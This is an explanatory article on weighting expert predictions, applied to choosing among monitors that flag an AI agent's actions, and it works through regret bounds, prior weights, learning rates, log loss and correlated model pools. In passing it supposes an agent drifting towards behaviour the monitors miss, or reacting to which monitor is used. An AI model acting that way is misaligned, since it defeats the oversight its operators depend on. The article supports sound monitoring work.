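# Choosing among AI models and monitors with prior-weighted expert aggregation

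## The problem and its terms

Prediction with expert advice is a part of machine learning theory that deals with using several sources of judgement without knowing beforehand which is best. A learner gives each source a weight, moves weight away from sources that err, and tries to do almost as well as the best single source. The sources can be weather forecasters, investment strategies, AI models or people.

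Suppose a team runs an AI agent and has four monitors, which are systems that label each of the agent's actions acceptable or not. Monitor A has been in use for years, and the team gives it 0.60 of its trust. B gets 0.25, C gets 0.14, and D, which is new, gets 0.01. A person later reviews every action and records the right label. The team expects to collect 1,000 of these labelled actions.

Each monitor is a candidate. Theorists call candidates "experts" because in the original form of the game a player hears advice from several experts before acting, but the theory doesn't require them to have any expertise. Hutter and Poland (2005), in *Adaptive Online Prediction by Following the Perturbed Leader*, point out that an expert may follow a very complicated strategy, and that only its losses enter the analysis. So a candidate may be a language model with a prompt, a keyword filter or a human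 reviewer.

A loss is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly a candidate did in one round. The simplest scheme scores a right verdict 0 and a wrong one 1, but this treats a missed harmful action and a false alarm as equally bad, which few teams would accept. A team that minds misses more can score a miss 1 and a false alarm 0.1, and every total below then uses those scores.

The number of rounds over which the team counts performance is the horizon, T, so here T = 1,000. Write ℓₜ(i) for the loss of candidate i in round t. Then

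L(i) = Σₜ ℓₜ(i), and regret against i = L(chooser) − L(i).

Suppose that over the 1,000 actions A makes 80 errors, B 60, C 100 and D 40, and that the verdicts the team acts on contain 55. The team's regret against D is 15. Its regret against A is −25, because it made 25 fewer errors than A. "Regret" on its own means regret against the best candidate in hindsight, here D. The team can identify that candidate only once all 1,000 labels are in. If the team had used A throughout, its regret would have been 40.

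The goal is regret that grows more slowly than the horizon, T. Regret divided by T then shrinks towards zero, so on average the chooser does almost as well as the best fixed candidate (Hoi, Sahoo and colleagues, 2018, *Online Learning*).

The shares 0.60, 0.25, 0.14 and 0.01 are the prior weights, written π. They sum to 1 and express how much the team trusts each expert before any round is scored, whether that trust comes from years of service, a vendor's test or a hunch. Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, studied pools in which one member never errs, and noted that changing the initial weights can lower the bound on mistakes for some members only by raising it for others. Giving A a weight of 0.60 protects the team more if A is best, but less if D is.

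### Selecting, drawing and mixing

Once it has weights, the team still needs a way to decide what to do with the next action. Suppose A labels it acceptable while B, C and D all flag it.

The team can select one candidate and act on its verdict. With A selected, the action passes.

The team can draw a candidate at random, with probabilities equal to the weights. The action then passes with probability 0.60. If the action was unacceptable, the expected loss is 0.60. For a team that draws, "regret" means regret averaged over the draws.

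It can instead mix the outputs by taking their weighted average, which gives a suspicion score of 0.40. If the action was unacceptable, the score is off by 0.60, the same as the expected loss of the draw. Under squared error, the mixture's loss is 0.36, against 0.60 for the draw, because squaring lowers the loss for a hedged answer. But a monitor that has to block or allow an action cannot output 0.40, so a team might turn the average into a verdict by weighted vote. Because A holds more than half of the weight, the vote matches A's verdict on every action until the weights change, even when the other three all disagree.

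The worst-case error bounds for voting are about twice those for drawing. When weight is split almost evenly, a vote can be wrong every time, while a draw is wrong only about half the time. Littlestone and Warmuth treat the vote, the draw and the averaged prediction as separate versions of their algorithm. They show that the draw's long-run error rate can come arbitrarily close to that of the best member of the pool, whereas their limiting bound for binary votes is twice as high. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) gives the best possible randomised rule for this setting. Up to negligible terms, the bound on its expected number of mistakes is half the nearly optimal bound for deterministic rules. These are worst-case bounds on average performance, which may be little comfort to a team explaining why an unlucky draw let a particular harmful action through.

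The feedback the team gets matters as much as how it acts. Under full feedback, the chooser sees the loss of every candidate in every round. The team has full feedback if it runs all four monitors on every action, because it can then score all four verdicts against a single label.

Under bandit feedback, a name taken from slot machines, the chooser sees only the loss of the candidate it used. A team that gives each task to one of four AI models is usually in this position. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2026) has a similar example of a doctor who can give a patient only one treatment and never sees what the others would have done.

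### Why the comparison is with the best candidate

The team is measured against D because any forecast of absolute performance, such as how many errors the team will make, needs an assumption about where the actions come from. If a vendor reports that a monitor errs on 5 percent of test actions, that figure applies to future actions only if they resemble the test actions.

Seldin observes that the standard guarantees for a model trained once and then deployed rely on this assumption (independent data from one unchanging distribution), and that deployment itself can break it. In his example, a network operator predicts congestion from past traffic and reroutes traffic accordingly, which makes the prediction wrong. Monitoring an agent involves the same feedback loop. Developers retrain the agent on what the monitors flag, users bring new tasks, and an agent under pressure to pass may drift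 towards behaviour the monitors do not flag.

Littlestone and Warmuth make no probabilistic assumptions about the inputs or the labels, and their bounds hold for the worst possible sequence. Under these conditions, no rule for choosing among candidates can offer an absolute guarantee of few errors. If a fair coin toss decides each candidate's loss in each round, any rule will average 500 errors in 1,000 rounds. A rule can still offer a relative guarantee, which limits how far the team's total exceeds the best monitor's. That difference can stay small because a run of hard actions adds to both totals.

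Regret counts only the errors a team makes beyond those of its best monitor, which is also the weakness of the measure. A team that made 415 errors when its best monitor made 400 has the same regret, 15, as the team above, which made 55 when its best monitor made 40.

Luck also contributes to regret. In the coin-tossing case no candidate has any skill, but the luckiest of four independent candidates would on average make about 16 fewer errors than the expected 500, only because it is picked after the results are known. So a modest positive regret need not mean that the team chose badly.

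"No assumption" does not always cover an agent that reacts to which monitor the team used. Seldin sets the problem up as a table of losses, with one row per candidate and one column per round. An adversary fills in the table before the first round, so the losses cannot depend on the team's choices. Hutter and Poland prove that their bounds also hold against an adversary who reacts to past choices, provided that the chooser uses fresh randomness in every round. But D's 40 errors are still counted on the actions that actually occurred. If the team had used D from the start, a reactive agent might have behaved differently, and regret does not measure that difference.

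### Why following the leader fails

Follow-the-leader, the obvious way to use the labels, acts each time on the monitor with the fewest errors so far. It can fail about as badly as any rule can.

de Rooij, van Erven and colleagues (2013), in *Follow the Leader If You Can, Hedge If You Must*, give an example with two candidates whose errors alternate. Call them X and Y. On the first action X answers "unsure", which costs one half, and Y is right. From then on exactly one of them errs each time, and they take turns.

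| Round | Loss of X | Loss of Y | Leader before the round | Loss from following the leader | Totals after the round (X, Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0 | tie | ¼ on average | ½, 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Y | 1 | ½, 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | X | 1 | 1½, 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | Y | 1 | 1½, 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | X | 1 | 2½, 2 |

The leading candidate is always the next to err. After 1,000 rounds, X has lost 499.5, Y has lost 500, and the follower has lost 999.25, so the follower's regret is 499.75, or about T/2. A team that tossed a coin between X and Y every round would expect to lose 499.75, for a regret of 0.25.

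Giving the more trusted candidate a head start does not fix this. In an unlucky sequence, that candidate can err until its lead is gone, with the follower making the same errors, and then the errors can alternate between candidates.

Hutter and Poland note that an adversary can provoke the maximal loss from any deterministic prediction, not only from follow-the-leader. If two monitors always disagree, there is a sequence of 1,000 rounds on which the team's rule picks the wrong one every time. The team then makes 1,000 errors, while the better monitor makes at most 500, because exactly one monitor is wrong in each round. The team can avoid this by drawing a monitor at random or mixing the two, because neither method stakes the whole round on one candidate. Randomness alone is not enough, because the weights must also change gradually. Follow-the-leader moves all its weight from one monitor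 to the other over a difference of half an error.

Errors that alternate perfectly are contrived, and follow-the-leader is a good rule on easy data. De Rooij and colleagues prove that its regret is at most the number of times one candidate overtakes another for the lead. If losses are independent draws from fixed distributions and one candidate is better on average, the lead changes only finitely many times. In their experiments, many more sophisticated methods did significantly worse than follow-the-leader. If D is the best monitor by a steady margin, a team using this rule will find it and stay with it. The rule is riskier when candidates are close in quality and weak in different places. If one monitor is poor on code and another on web browsing, and the agent's work swings between the two, the team may keep switching to a monitor just after the work that suited it has ended.

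### Origins

The statistician James Hannan published the first results of this kind in 1957, for players who face the same game repeatedly. *A Conversation with James Hannan* (Gilliland and Ramamoorthi, 2010) describes his strategy as a smoothed version of the best reply to the opponent's past moves. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi suspect that his cryptic notation kept the work from wider notice until the 1990s, and they count a 1993 method for selecting forecasters as an unrecognised case of it. Computer scientists came to the problem separately. Littlestone and Warmuth, whose first versions date from 1989, started from a rule that discards a candidate at its first error, and so has no candidates left once all have erred. Their weighted majority algorithm instead cuts an erring candidate's weight by a fixed factor. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) generalised both that algorithm and the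 Bayesian rule for updating beliefs. In 1997 Freund and Schapire published Hedge, which uses only the candidates' losses, not their predictions, and shrinks each weight exponentially as those losses add up. Textbook accounts such as Seldin's start Hedge from equal weights, but *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) states it with an arbitrary prior π. A team that starts with 0.60 on one monitor and 0.01 on another needs this second form.

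## How exponential weights combines a prior with a record

Exponential weights, the family of rules to which Hedge belongs, builds each candidate's weight from two factors: the trust it had at the start and a penalty for its losses since. After t rounds the weight of candidate i is

wₜ(i) = πᵢ · exp(−η · Lₜ(i)).

Here πᵢ is the prior weight of i and Lₜ(i) is its total loss through round t. The learning rate η > 0 sets how strongly each unit of loss lowers the weight. Dividing each weight by the sum of the weights gives shares that add up to 1. In round t + 1, the team uses these shares as the probabilities of a random draw or as the weights in an average of the monitors' outputs.

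*Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* also gives the rule in a round-by-round form, which multiplies each current share by exp(−η × the loss in this round) and then rescales the shares so that they sum to 1. Both forms give the same results because losses add up in the exponent. So the team needs to keep only one number per monitor, and the order of a monitor's errors doesn't affect its weight.

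### Thirty actions with four monitors

Take η = 0.5. An error then multiplies a monitor's weight by exp(−0.5), about 0.61, and a right verdict leaves the weight alone. Suppose that the first 30 actions are hard ones, and that in every ten of them A makes 4 errors, B makes 3, C makes 3 and D makes none. After ten actions the weights are

- A: 0.60 · exp(−2) = 0.0812
- B: 0.25 · exp(−1.5) = 0.0558
- C: 0.14 · exp(−1.5) = 0.0312
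- D: 0.01 · exp(0) = 0.0100

They sum to 0.1782, so A's share is 0.0812 / 0.1782, or 45.6 percent. The same calculation at later checkpoints gives this table.

| Share of weight (%) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 1.0 |
| After 10 actions | 45.6 | 31.3 | 17.5 | 5.6 |
| After 20 actions | 27.2 | 30.8 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
| After 30 actions | 9.4 | 17.6 | 9.8 | 63.2 |

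D's weight stays at 0.01, and its share grows only because the other weights shrink. B's share rises at first because A's weight shrinks faster than B's, then falls as D's share grows.

The learning rate η determines how many errors it takes to overcome a difference in prior weight. The ratio of D's weight to A's is (0.01 / 0.60) · exp(η · [L(A) − L(D)]), so the two weights are equal once A has made ln(60) / η more errors than D. With η = 0.5 that is 8.2 errors, and D passes A at A's ninth error, early in the third batch of ten. With η = 0.1 it is 41 errors. A very large η gives almost all the weight to whichever monitor has the fewest errors, which is follow-the-leader again, and an η close to zero leaves the weights close to the prior.

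### The regret bound, step by step

The proof follows a single quantity, the sum of the weights before rescaling:

Wₜ = Σᵢ πᵢ · exp(−η · Lₜ(i)).

The total weight W starts at W₀ = 1, because the prior weights sum to 1, and it can only fall. In the example, it is 0.178 after ten actions and 0.0158 after thirty. A chooser that loses a lot drives W down quickly, but W can never fall below the weight of any one candidate. So if some candidate has lost little, the chooser cannot have lost very much either.

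Start with the fall in a single round. Write pₜ(i) for the share of i at the start of round t, and mₜ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) · ℓₜ(i) for the expected loss of a team that draws a monitor according to these shares. The round-by-round form of the rule gives

Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ = Σᵢ pₜ(i) · exp(−η · ℓₜ(i)).

If all candidates had the same loss, the right-hand side would equal exp(−η · mₜ). When their losses differ it is larger, because the exponential function is convex. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for random quantities that stay within a fixed range, limits how much larger. For losses between 0 and 1,

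Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ ≤ exp(−η · mₜ + η²/8).

As a check, suppose that only A errs on the first action. W falls from 1 to 0.60 · 0.6065 + 0.40 = 0.7639. The expected loss is 0.60, so the lemma's upper bound on W is exp(−0.30 + 0.03125) = 0.7643, only about 0.0004 above the actual value.

Now multiply these inequalities over all T rounds. With M for the total expected loss of the team,

W_T ≤ exp(−η · M + η²T/8).

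For the other side, drop every term of W_T except the one that belongs to candidate i:

W_T ≥ πᵢ · exp(−η · L(i)).

Putting the two together, taking logarithms and dividing by η gives the bound:

M − L(i) ≤ ln(1/πᵢ)/η + ηT/8.

The bound holds for every candidate at once, on any sequence of losses between 0 and 1. It also applies to a team that averages the candidates' outputs instead of drawing one candidate at random, provided the loss is convex in the output. The loss of the average is then at most the average of the losses.

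The prior term, ln(1/πᵢ)/η, is larger when candidate i starts with less weight, and it does not grow with the number of rounds. The horizon term, ηT/8, accounts for moving weight in response to losses that may turn out to be noise, and it grows by η/8 each round. A higher learning rate η lowers the prior term and raises the horizon term, so choosing η means balancing the two.

Following one candidate's share, instead of the whole sum, gives a slightly sharper version. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) uses Hoeffding's lemma to show that, in each round,

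mₜ − ℓₜ(i) ≤ (1/η) · ln(pₜ₊₁(i) / pₜ(i)) + η/8.

When we sum over the rounds, all the shares cancel except the first and the last. Regret against i is therefore at most ln(final share / prior share)/η + ηT/8, which the team can calculate at any time from its own weights. In the example, A's share has fallen from 0.60 to 0.094 after 30 actions, so regret against A is at most −1.8. A made 12 errors, so a team that draws a monitor expects at most 10.2. By convexity, it also expects at least ln(1/W)/η, which is 8.3. The team therefore expects between 8.3 and 10.2 errors, whatever order they come in, compared with 12 for A, 9 each for B and C, and none for D. Exponential weights does better here than A, the most trusted monitor, and about as well as B. Nearly all the team's expected errors come from starting D at 1 percent.

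### Where the proof needs bounded losses

Only the step with Hoeffding's lemma uses the assumption that losses lie between 0 and 1. *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* (2026) states the bound for rewards between 0 and any ceiling B, which makes the horizon term ηB²T/8. The same bound applies to losses, since a reward is B minus the loss. If a team scores a missed sabotage attempt as 10 and every other error as 1, the horizon term is 100 times larger at the same η. If the team also divides η by 10, both terms of the bound grow tenfold, just as they would if the same regret were measured in units a tenth the size. This proof gives no bound if losses have no ceiling.

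The horizon term is also pessimistic when good candidates rarely err. Seldin replaces Hoeffding's lemma with the inequality eˣ ≤ 1 + x + x²/2, which holds for x ≤ 0. He starts from equal weights, but the argument works in the same way with any prior. In place of ηT/8 the bound then has

(η/2) · Σₜ Σᵢ pₜ(i) · ℓₜ(i)².

When a right verdict has a loss of 0 and a wrong one has a loss of 1, squaring a loss does not change it, so this expression equals ηM/2. It grows with the team's expected errors instead of with the number of rounds. Over the full 1,000 actions, D makes 40 errors. With η still at 0.5, the version with Hoeffding's lemma bounds regret at 9.2 + 62.5, or about 72. For the same algorithm, Seldin's version gives M ≤ (40 + 9.2)/0.75, or 65.6, so regret is at most about 26.

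In the worst case, there is little room to improve on exponential weights. With equal prior weights on K candidates and the best learning rate for a known horizon of T rounds, the Hoeffding bound on regret is √(½ · T · ln K). Seldin uses the coin-tossing candidates described earlier to show that every rule's average regret on such losses approaches this value as T and K grow. With only four candidates and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 26 errors, while coin tosses force an average regret of about 16.

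The bound extends from a single candidate to a fixed mixture of candidates. Let u be any set of weights that sum to 1, and average the share-by-share inequality over u. The result is

M − Σᵢ uᵢ · L(i) ≤ KL(u‖π)/η + ηT/8, where KL(u‖π) = Σᵢ uᵢ · ln(uᵢ/πᵢ).

The KL divergence, KL(u‖π), measures how far the weights u are from the prior. It is zero when they are equal and ln(1/πᵢ) when u puts all its weight on candidate i. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* points out that the bound with this term is tighter than the average of the separate bounds. For an even split between B and D, the KL divergence is ln 10, about 2.3, whereas the average of ln(1/πᵢ) for the two is ln 20, about 3.0.

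The difference matters when several candidates turn out to be about equally good. If k of n equally trusted candidates tie for best, comparing the team with an even mixture of those k gives a divergence of ln(n/k), as *Efficient Online Submodular Maximization with Bandit Feedback* calculates for its own use of the bound. With unequal weights, the prior weights of the tied candidates add up, so a team that gives 0.02 to each of three near-identical versions of a monitor is protected as if it had given 0.06 to one of them.

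### Log loss and Bayes' theorem

So far each monitor has given a verdict, but many can instead output a probability that an action is unacceptable. Log loss is a natural way to score these probabilities. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the monitor gave to the label the reviewer recorded. A monitor that gave that label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, and one that gave it 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.

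With log loss and η = 1, the factor exp(−L(i)) is the product of the probabilities that candidate i gave to the recorded labels, which statisticians call the likelihood. So the weight of i is its prior times its likelihood, and rescaling the weights to sum to 1 gives the posterior probabilities of Bayes' theorem. *The Many Faces of Exponential Weights in Online Learning* (van der Hoeven, van Erven and Kotłowski, 2018) describes Bayesian updating as the special case of exponential weights with these two settings.

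In one example round, A outputs 0.2 for an action, B and C output 0.5 and D outputs 0.9, and the reviewer then labels the action unacceptable. Multiplying each prior share by the corresponding output gives 0.60 · 0.2 = 0.120 for A, 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125 for B, 0.14 · 0.5 = 0.070 for C and 0.01 · 0.9 = 0.009 for D. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.324, gives new shares of 37.0, 38.6, 21.6 and 2.8 percent.

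That sum is also the weighted average of the four outputs, so it is the probability that the mixture gave to the recorded label. In other words, Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁ equals exp(−loss of the mixture) exactly, with no need for Hoeffding's lemma. Multiplying over the rounds gives

L(mixture) = ln(1/W_T) ≤ L(i) + ln(1/πᵢ).

Regret against i is at most ln(1/πᵢ), regardless of the number of rounds. This limit is 0.51 for A and 4.6 for D. The limit for D means that the mixture gave the whole sequence of labels at least one hundredth of the probability that D gave it.

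A team can also update more cautiously by lowering the learning rate η, for instance when its actions come in near-identical batches that repeat the same evidence. *Confidence Estimation via Sequential Likelihood Mixing* (2025) shows that under log loss, any η up to 1 keeps the regret within a constant limit of ln(1/πᵢ)/η, so halving η doubles the limit.

Bayesian updating usually assumes that one of the candidates describes how the labels arise. The regret bound does not need this assumption, because it follows from arithmetic on the probabilities the candidates gave. But without the assumption, D's 63 percent of the weight after 30 actions in the earlier example is not a 63 percent probability that D is the best monitor. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2023), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, note that Hedge's weights can be viewed as posterior probabilities of the experts. For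 right-or-wrong scoring, the factor exp(−η) per error is what Bayes' theorem gives to someone who thinks that the correct monitor errs at random with probability 1/(1 + exp(η)), which is 38 percent for η = 0.5. Few teams would choose a monitor they expected to err that often, so a learning rate that suits the worst-case bound can look too slow to a Bayesian.

Log loss has no upper limit, so a monitor that gives probability 0 to an event that then happens has infinite loss, and its weight drops to zero permanently. The mixture's loss stays finite as long as some other candidate with positive weight gave the event a positive probability. A monitor that outputs only 0 or 1 would lose all its weight after its first error, just as the early rule discarded any candidate that erred. A team can prevent this by moving extreme outputs to, say, 0.01 and 0.99 before scoring them.

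Yang-Zhao and colleagues use this form of the rule inside an agent that receives models of its environment from a human operator. Each model predicts the agent's next reward, and the agent weights the models by their log loss on those predictions. It then takes the action with the highest weighted estimate of future reward. A model that predicts accurately therefore gains weight even if the rewards it predicts are low.

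The set of candidates can be infinite. Van der Hoeven and colleagues consider every forecaster that always predicts the same probability w, for w between 0 and 1. When the prior is spread over this whole range, no single w has positive prior weight, so ln(1/πᵢ) would be infinite. Regret still has a finite bound because values of w close to the best one do almost as well, and together they have positive prior weight. With a suitable prior, the average forecast in round t is (the number of events so far + ½)/t, and regret against the best w is at most ln(2√T), which is 4.1 for T = 1,000. A team could use this forecaster as a baseline for the overall rate of unacceptable actions. If the first nine actions were all fine, it would forecast a 5 percent chance that the tenth is unacceptable.

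### When averaging outputs beats drawing one candidate

Log loss is the cleanest member of a larger class. A loss is exp-concave, for a given η, if exp(−η × loss) is a concave function of the prediction, which means that its value at an average of predictions is at least the average of its values. Applied to the weighted average of the candidates' outputs, this gives

exp(−η · loss of the mixture) ≥ Σᵢ pₜ(i) · exp(−η · ℓₜ(i)) = Wₜ / Wₜ₋₁.

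This inequality takes the place of Hoeffding's lemma, and it has no η²/8 in it. The rest of the proof goes through unchanged, with the result that

L(mixture) − L(i) ≤ ln(1/πᵢ)/η.

Squared error is exp-concave when predictions and outcomes lie in a bounded interval. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* gives the constant as η = 1/(2(b − a)²) for the interval from a to b, which is ½ for scores between 0 and 1. A team that averages its monitors' scores and measures squared error therefore has regret of at most 2 · ln(1/πᵢ) over any number of rounds, which is 1.0 against A and 9.2 against D.

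The horizon term disappears because averaging the monitors' outputs reduces the loss when they disagree. On the unacceptable action that only A passed, the draw had an average loss of 0.60, while the mixture had a squared error of 0.36. The difference of 0.24 is the weighted variance of the four outputs, and under squared error the reduction from averaging always equals that variance. When the monitors agree, averaging doesn't reduce the loss, but there is also no risk in having weight on the wrong monitor.

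Van der Hoeven and colleagues split regret into a KL term and a "mixability gap" for each round, which is the chooser's loss minus ln(Wₜ₋₁/Wₜ)/η. In this round, with η = 0.5, ln(Wₜ₋₁/Wₜ)/η is 0.539, so the gap is +0.061 for the draw and −0.179 for the average. The gap for a draw can be as large as η/8 in each round, and these gaps add up to the horizon term. The gap for an average is never positive under an exp-concave loss. Kamalaruban, Williamson and Zhang (2018), in *Exp-Concavity of Proper Composite Losses*, contrast the constant regret that such losses allow with the √T rate for convex losses in general. Absolute error is convex but has no curvature, so averaging doesn't reduce the loss under it in this example.

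*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026), which studies training AI systems with noisy expert feedback, relies on the same guarantee. It runs exponential weights over a finite class of policies and sets the learning rate equal to the exp-concavity constant.

The plain average is not always the best way to combine outputs. A weaker condition, mixability, requires only that some prediction satisfy the inequality above, whether or not it is the average. *Non-stationary Online Learning for Curved Losses* (2025) treats exp-concavity as the special case in which the average satisfies it. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives squared error on the interval from −1 to 1 a mixability constant of ½, which becomes 2 for scores between 0 and 1. That is four times the exp-concavity constant, so the regret limit against D falls from 9.2 to 2.3. To get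 this lower limit, a team has to choose the prediction whose worst case over the possible labels is best, given the current weights. For yes-or-no outcomes, Kamalaruban and colleagues show that a suitable change of scale makes a mixable loss exp-concave with the same constant, provided the loss is proper, meaning that reporting the true probability minimises its expected value. The team can then instead convert the scores to the new scale, average them there and convert back. Neither method improves the limit for log loss, because the plain average already satisfies the inequality with equality.

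Low regret under squared error can make a team look better than it is, though. With the four coin-tossing monitors, the luckiest has a total squared error of about 484 over 1,000 actions, while an even average of the four has about 313. The average beats every monitor but still contains no information about which actions are harmful. A constant score of 0.5 would have an even lower total of 250.

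The guarantee for averaging also covers only the score. A team that ranks actions by suspicion and sends the highest-ranked ones to a reviewer can use the average directly, and the average's squared error or log loss is a fair measure of its quality. If the system must block or allow each action, a team that wants the regret bound for right-or-wrong errors has to draw a monitor at random instead of voting, and that bound includes the horizon term.

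## What a poor prior costs when every candidate is scored

For a team that draws a monitor at random, the bound ln(1/πᵢ)/η + ηT/8 limits the expected number of errors beyond those of monitor i. Suppose the team uses the best learning rate for four equally trusted monitors, η = √(8 · ln 4 / T), which is 0.105 for T = 1,000. The horizon term, ηT/8, is then 13.2 errors whichever monitor is best, so the bound varies only with the prior term, ln(1/πᵢ)/η.

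| Best monitor | Prior weight | Prior term | Guaranteed regret | Guaranteed regret with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| B | 0.25 | 13.2 | 26.3 | 26.3 |
| C | 0.14 | 18.7 | 31.8 | 26.3 |
| D | 0.01 | 43.7 | 56.9 | 26.3 |

Compared with equal weights, the team's prior improves the guarantee by 8 errors if A is best and worsens it by 31 if D is best.

D's prior weight is 1/25 of an equal share, yet its guarantee is only about twice as large, because the prior enters through a logarithm. Each time A errs and D does not, D's weight relative to A's grows by a factor of exp(η), about 1.11, so a fixed number of such errors offsets any given ratio of weights. Halving a candidate's prior weight adds 6.6 errors to its guarantee, and dividing it by ten adds 21.9, however small the weight already was.

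All four guarantees hold at once, so the team can use whichever gives the lowest total. In the full example, A makes 80 errors, B 60, C 100 and D 40. Adding each monitor's regret bound gives limits of 98, 86, 132 and 97 errors. The lowest limit comes from B, although D is the better monitor. With equal weights, the lowest limit would be 66, from D. Because B also performs fairly well, the prior raises the guaranteed total by 20 errors, rather than the 31 it would add if the team had only D's guarantee.

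The team will usually do better than its guarantee. *The concentration game* (Balsubramani, 2026) replaces the regret inequality with an exact equation, which requires every prior weight to be positive. With a constant η, regret against candidate i equals ln(final share / prior share)/η plus a nonnegative term that depends on how much the candidates' losses differ within each round. The regret therefore includes the full prior term, ln(1/πᵢ)/η, only if i ends up with all the weight.

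After the 1,000 actions, D has 20 percent of the weight, so the first part of the team's regret against D is 28.5 errors. When every loss is 0 or 1, the total weight W shrinks in each round by a factor of exactly 1 − (1 − exp(−η)) · mₜ, where mₜ is the team's expected loss in that round. The second part is therefore at most 3.7 errors here. This puts the team's expected total between 68.5 and 72.2 errors, regardless of the order in which the monitors err. With equal starting weights, it would be between 51.9 and 54.7. On this record, the low prior on D adds about 14 to 20 expected errors, but the team is still expected to make at least 7 fewer than if it had used A throughout.

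### How long a distrusted monitor takes to catch up

At this learning rate, D's weight draws level with A's once A has made 38.9 more errors than D. If D errs less often than A by a steady gap per action, the number of actions this takes is

catch-up time = ln(π_A/π_D) / (η · gap).

If A errs on 9 percent of actions and D on 4 percent, the gap is 0.05 and D takes about 780 actions to match A's weight. In the running example the gap is 0.04, so D doesn't match A until around action 972. Even then, B has more weight than either. B errs on 6 percent of actions, and D would need more than 1,500 actions to overtake it.

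The next table varies D's prior weight. A stays at 0.60, and B and C absorb the difference.

| Prior weight of D | Guaranteed regret if D is best | Catch-up time with A, gap 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 340 actions |
| 0.01 | 57 | 778 actions |
| 0.001 | 79 | 1,215 actions |
| 0.000001 | 144 | 2,527 actions |

These times assume evenly spaced errors. If A and D instead err independently at random, at rates of 9 and 4 percent, the crossing could easily come 200 actions earlier or later.

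The extra errors from a poor prior build up while D's weight is behind and level off once D has most of the weight. A short deployment limits these errors. Over 200 actions, a monitor with a gap of 0.05 avoids only 10 errors, so a team that never comes to trust it makes roughly 10 extra errors at most. Over 10,000 actions, the same monitor avoids 500 errors. At the same η, the prior term is still only 43.7 errors, although the horizon term has grown to 132.

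Luo and Schapire (2015), in *Achieving All with No Parameters*, prove a related result for an algorithm that needs no learning rate. If losses are independent between rounds and one candidate's expected loss is always lower than every other's by at least α, expected regret is of order ln(1/π)/α and hardly grows with the horizon. But the constants are large. For D with α = 0.05, their formula allows about 480 errors, so the result is useful only for deployments much longer than 1,000 actions.

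### Zero weight and small weights

A candidate with a prior weight of zero stays at zero, even if it is always right and the others are always wrong, because each update only multiplies its weight. In the bound, ln(1/0) is infinite, so the team has no guarantee against that candidate, and its catch-up time is also infinite. *Optimizing the Preconditioner* (2026), which runs Hedge with an arbitrary prior inside a larger optimisation method, rules this out by requiring every weight to be positive.

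Zero is the right weight for a monitor the team has decided never to act on, for instance because it sends confidential data to an outside company. A small positive weight is better for a monitor the team only doubts, because it takes very little weight from the others.

Suppose the team keeps 80 percent of its prior and spreads the other 20 percent evenly over the four monitors. A's weight falls from 0.60 to 0.53, B's stays at 0.25, C's rises to 0.162 and D's rises to 0.058. The guarantee if D is best improves from 57 errors to 40, while the guarantee if A is best worsens from 18.0 to 19.2. Whatever prior the team starts from, this blend can worsen a monitor's guarantee by at most ln(1/0.8)/η, or 2.1 errors.

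### Good groups and near-copies

The table above treats one monitor as best. If several are about equally good, the KL form of the bound gives a smaller limit on regret because it uses the sum of their prior weights. If B and C make the same number of errors, the team's regret against them is at most ln(1/0.39)/η + 13.2, or 22.1 errors, compared with limits of 26.3 for B alone and 31.8 for C alone.

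In *Prediction with Advice of Unknown Number of Experts*, Chernov and Vovk (2014) motivate such bounds with a pool in which each expert has several names. Much of the advice is then identical, so the bound should depend on the effective number of experts. They prove that some strategy has regret of at most 2√(T · ln(1/ε)) + 7√T against any level of loss that experts with total prior weight ε achieve. The strategy doesn't need to know ε or T in advance. For T = 1,000, the second term alone is 221 errors, so the bound is useful to the team only over very long horizons. Later work replaced the fraction ε with the KL divergence from a prior, as *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) recounts.

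Identical copies affect exponential weights only through the prior. If the team splits A's weight of 0.60 into 0.12 for each of five identical copies, the five weights shrink by the same factor each round and always add up to what A's weight would have been. But if the team gives equal weight to every item on a list with five copies of A alongside B, C and D, A gets 62.5 percent of the weight without anyone having decided to trust it more. At η = 0.105, the guarantee against D then rises from 26.3 errors to 32.9. The increase is mild, again because the guarantee depends on the logarithm of the prior. In a weighted vote, however, the copies of A would start with a majority.

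This can matter a lot when votes are combined. When *SPOCC* (2019) added copies of one classifier to a small pool, accuracy dropped severely for weighted votes, including exponentially weighted ones. One method that learned how the classifiers' outputs were related kept its accuracy because exact copies added no information, though *SPOCC* predicts that slightly altered copies would reduce its accuracy too.

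Real pools contain near-copies more often than exact copies. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models from 8 families on questions about images. Five of the models were from the Qwen2.5-VL family. The correlation between two models' scores across questions averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. By one measure based on these correlations, the 17 models were worth about three independent voters. On 2.5 percent of the questions in the largest test, the most accurate model was right and the majority was wrong. Weighting votes by accuracy got none of these questions right, which is unsurprising given how Bugaud selected them.

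One repair is to set weights by family first and then divide each family's share among its members. Weighting families equally, instead of models, cuts the Qwen2.5-VL family's share of Bugaud's pool from 29 percent to 12.5 percent, but it also raises the share of the single Phi model, one of the weakest in the pool, from 6 percent to 12.5 percent. Bugaud found that treating families more equally can amplify weak ones and can lower accuracy on questions that involve reading text, where the largest family was also the strongest. The version that improved on accuracy-weighted voting in all three tests divided each model's weight by family size to the power of 0.4, well short of full division, and also took the family's quality into account. The gains were between 0.17 and 0.31 percentage points.

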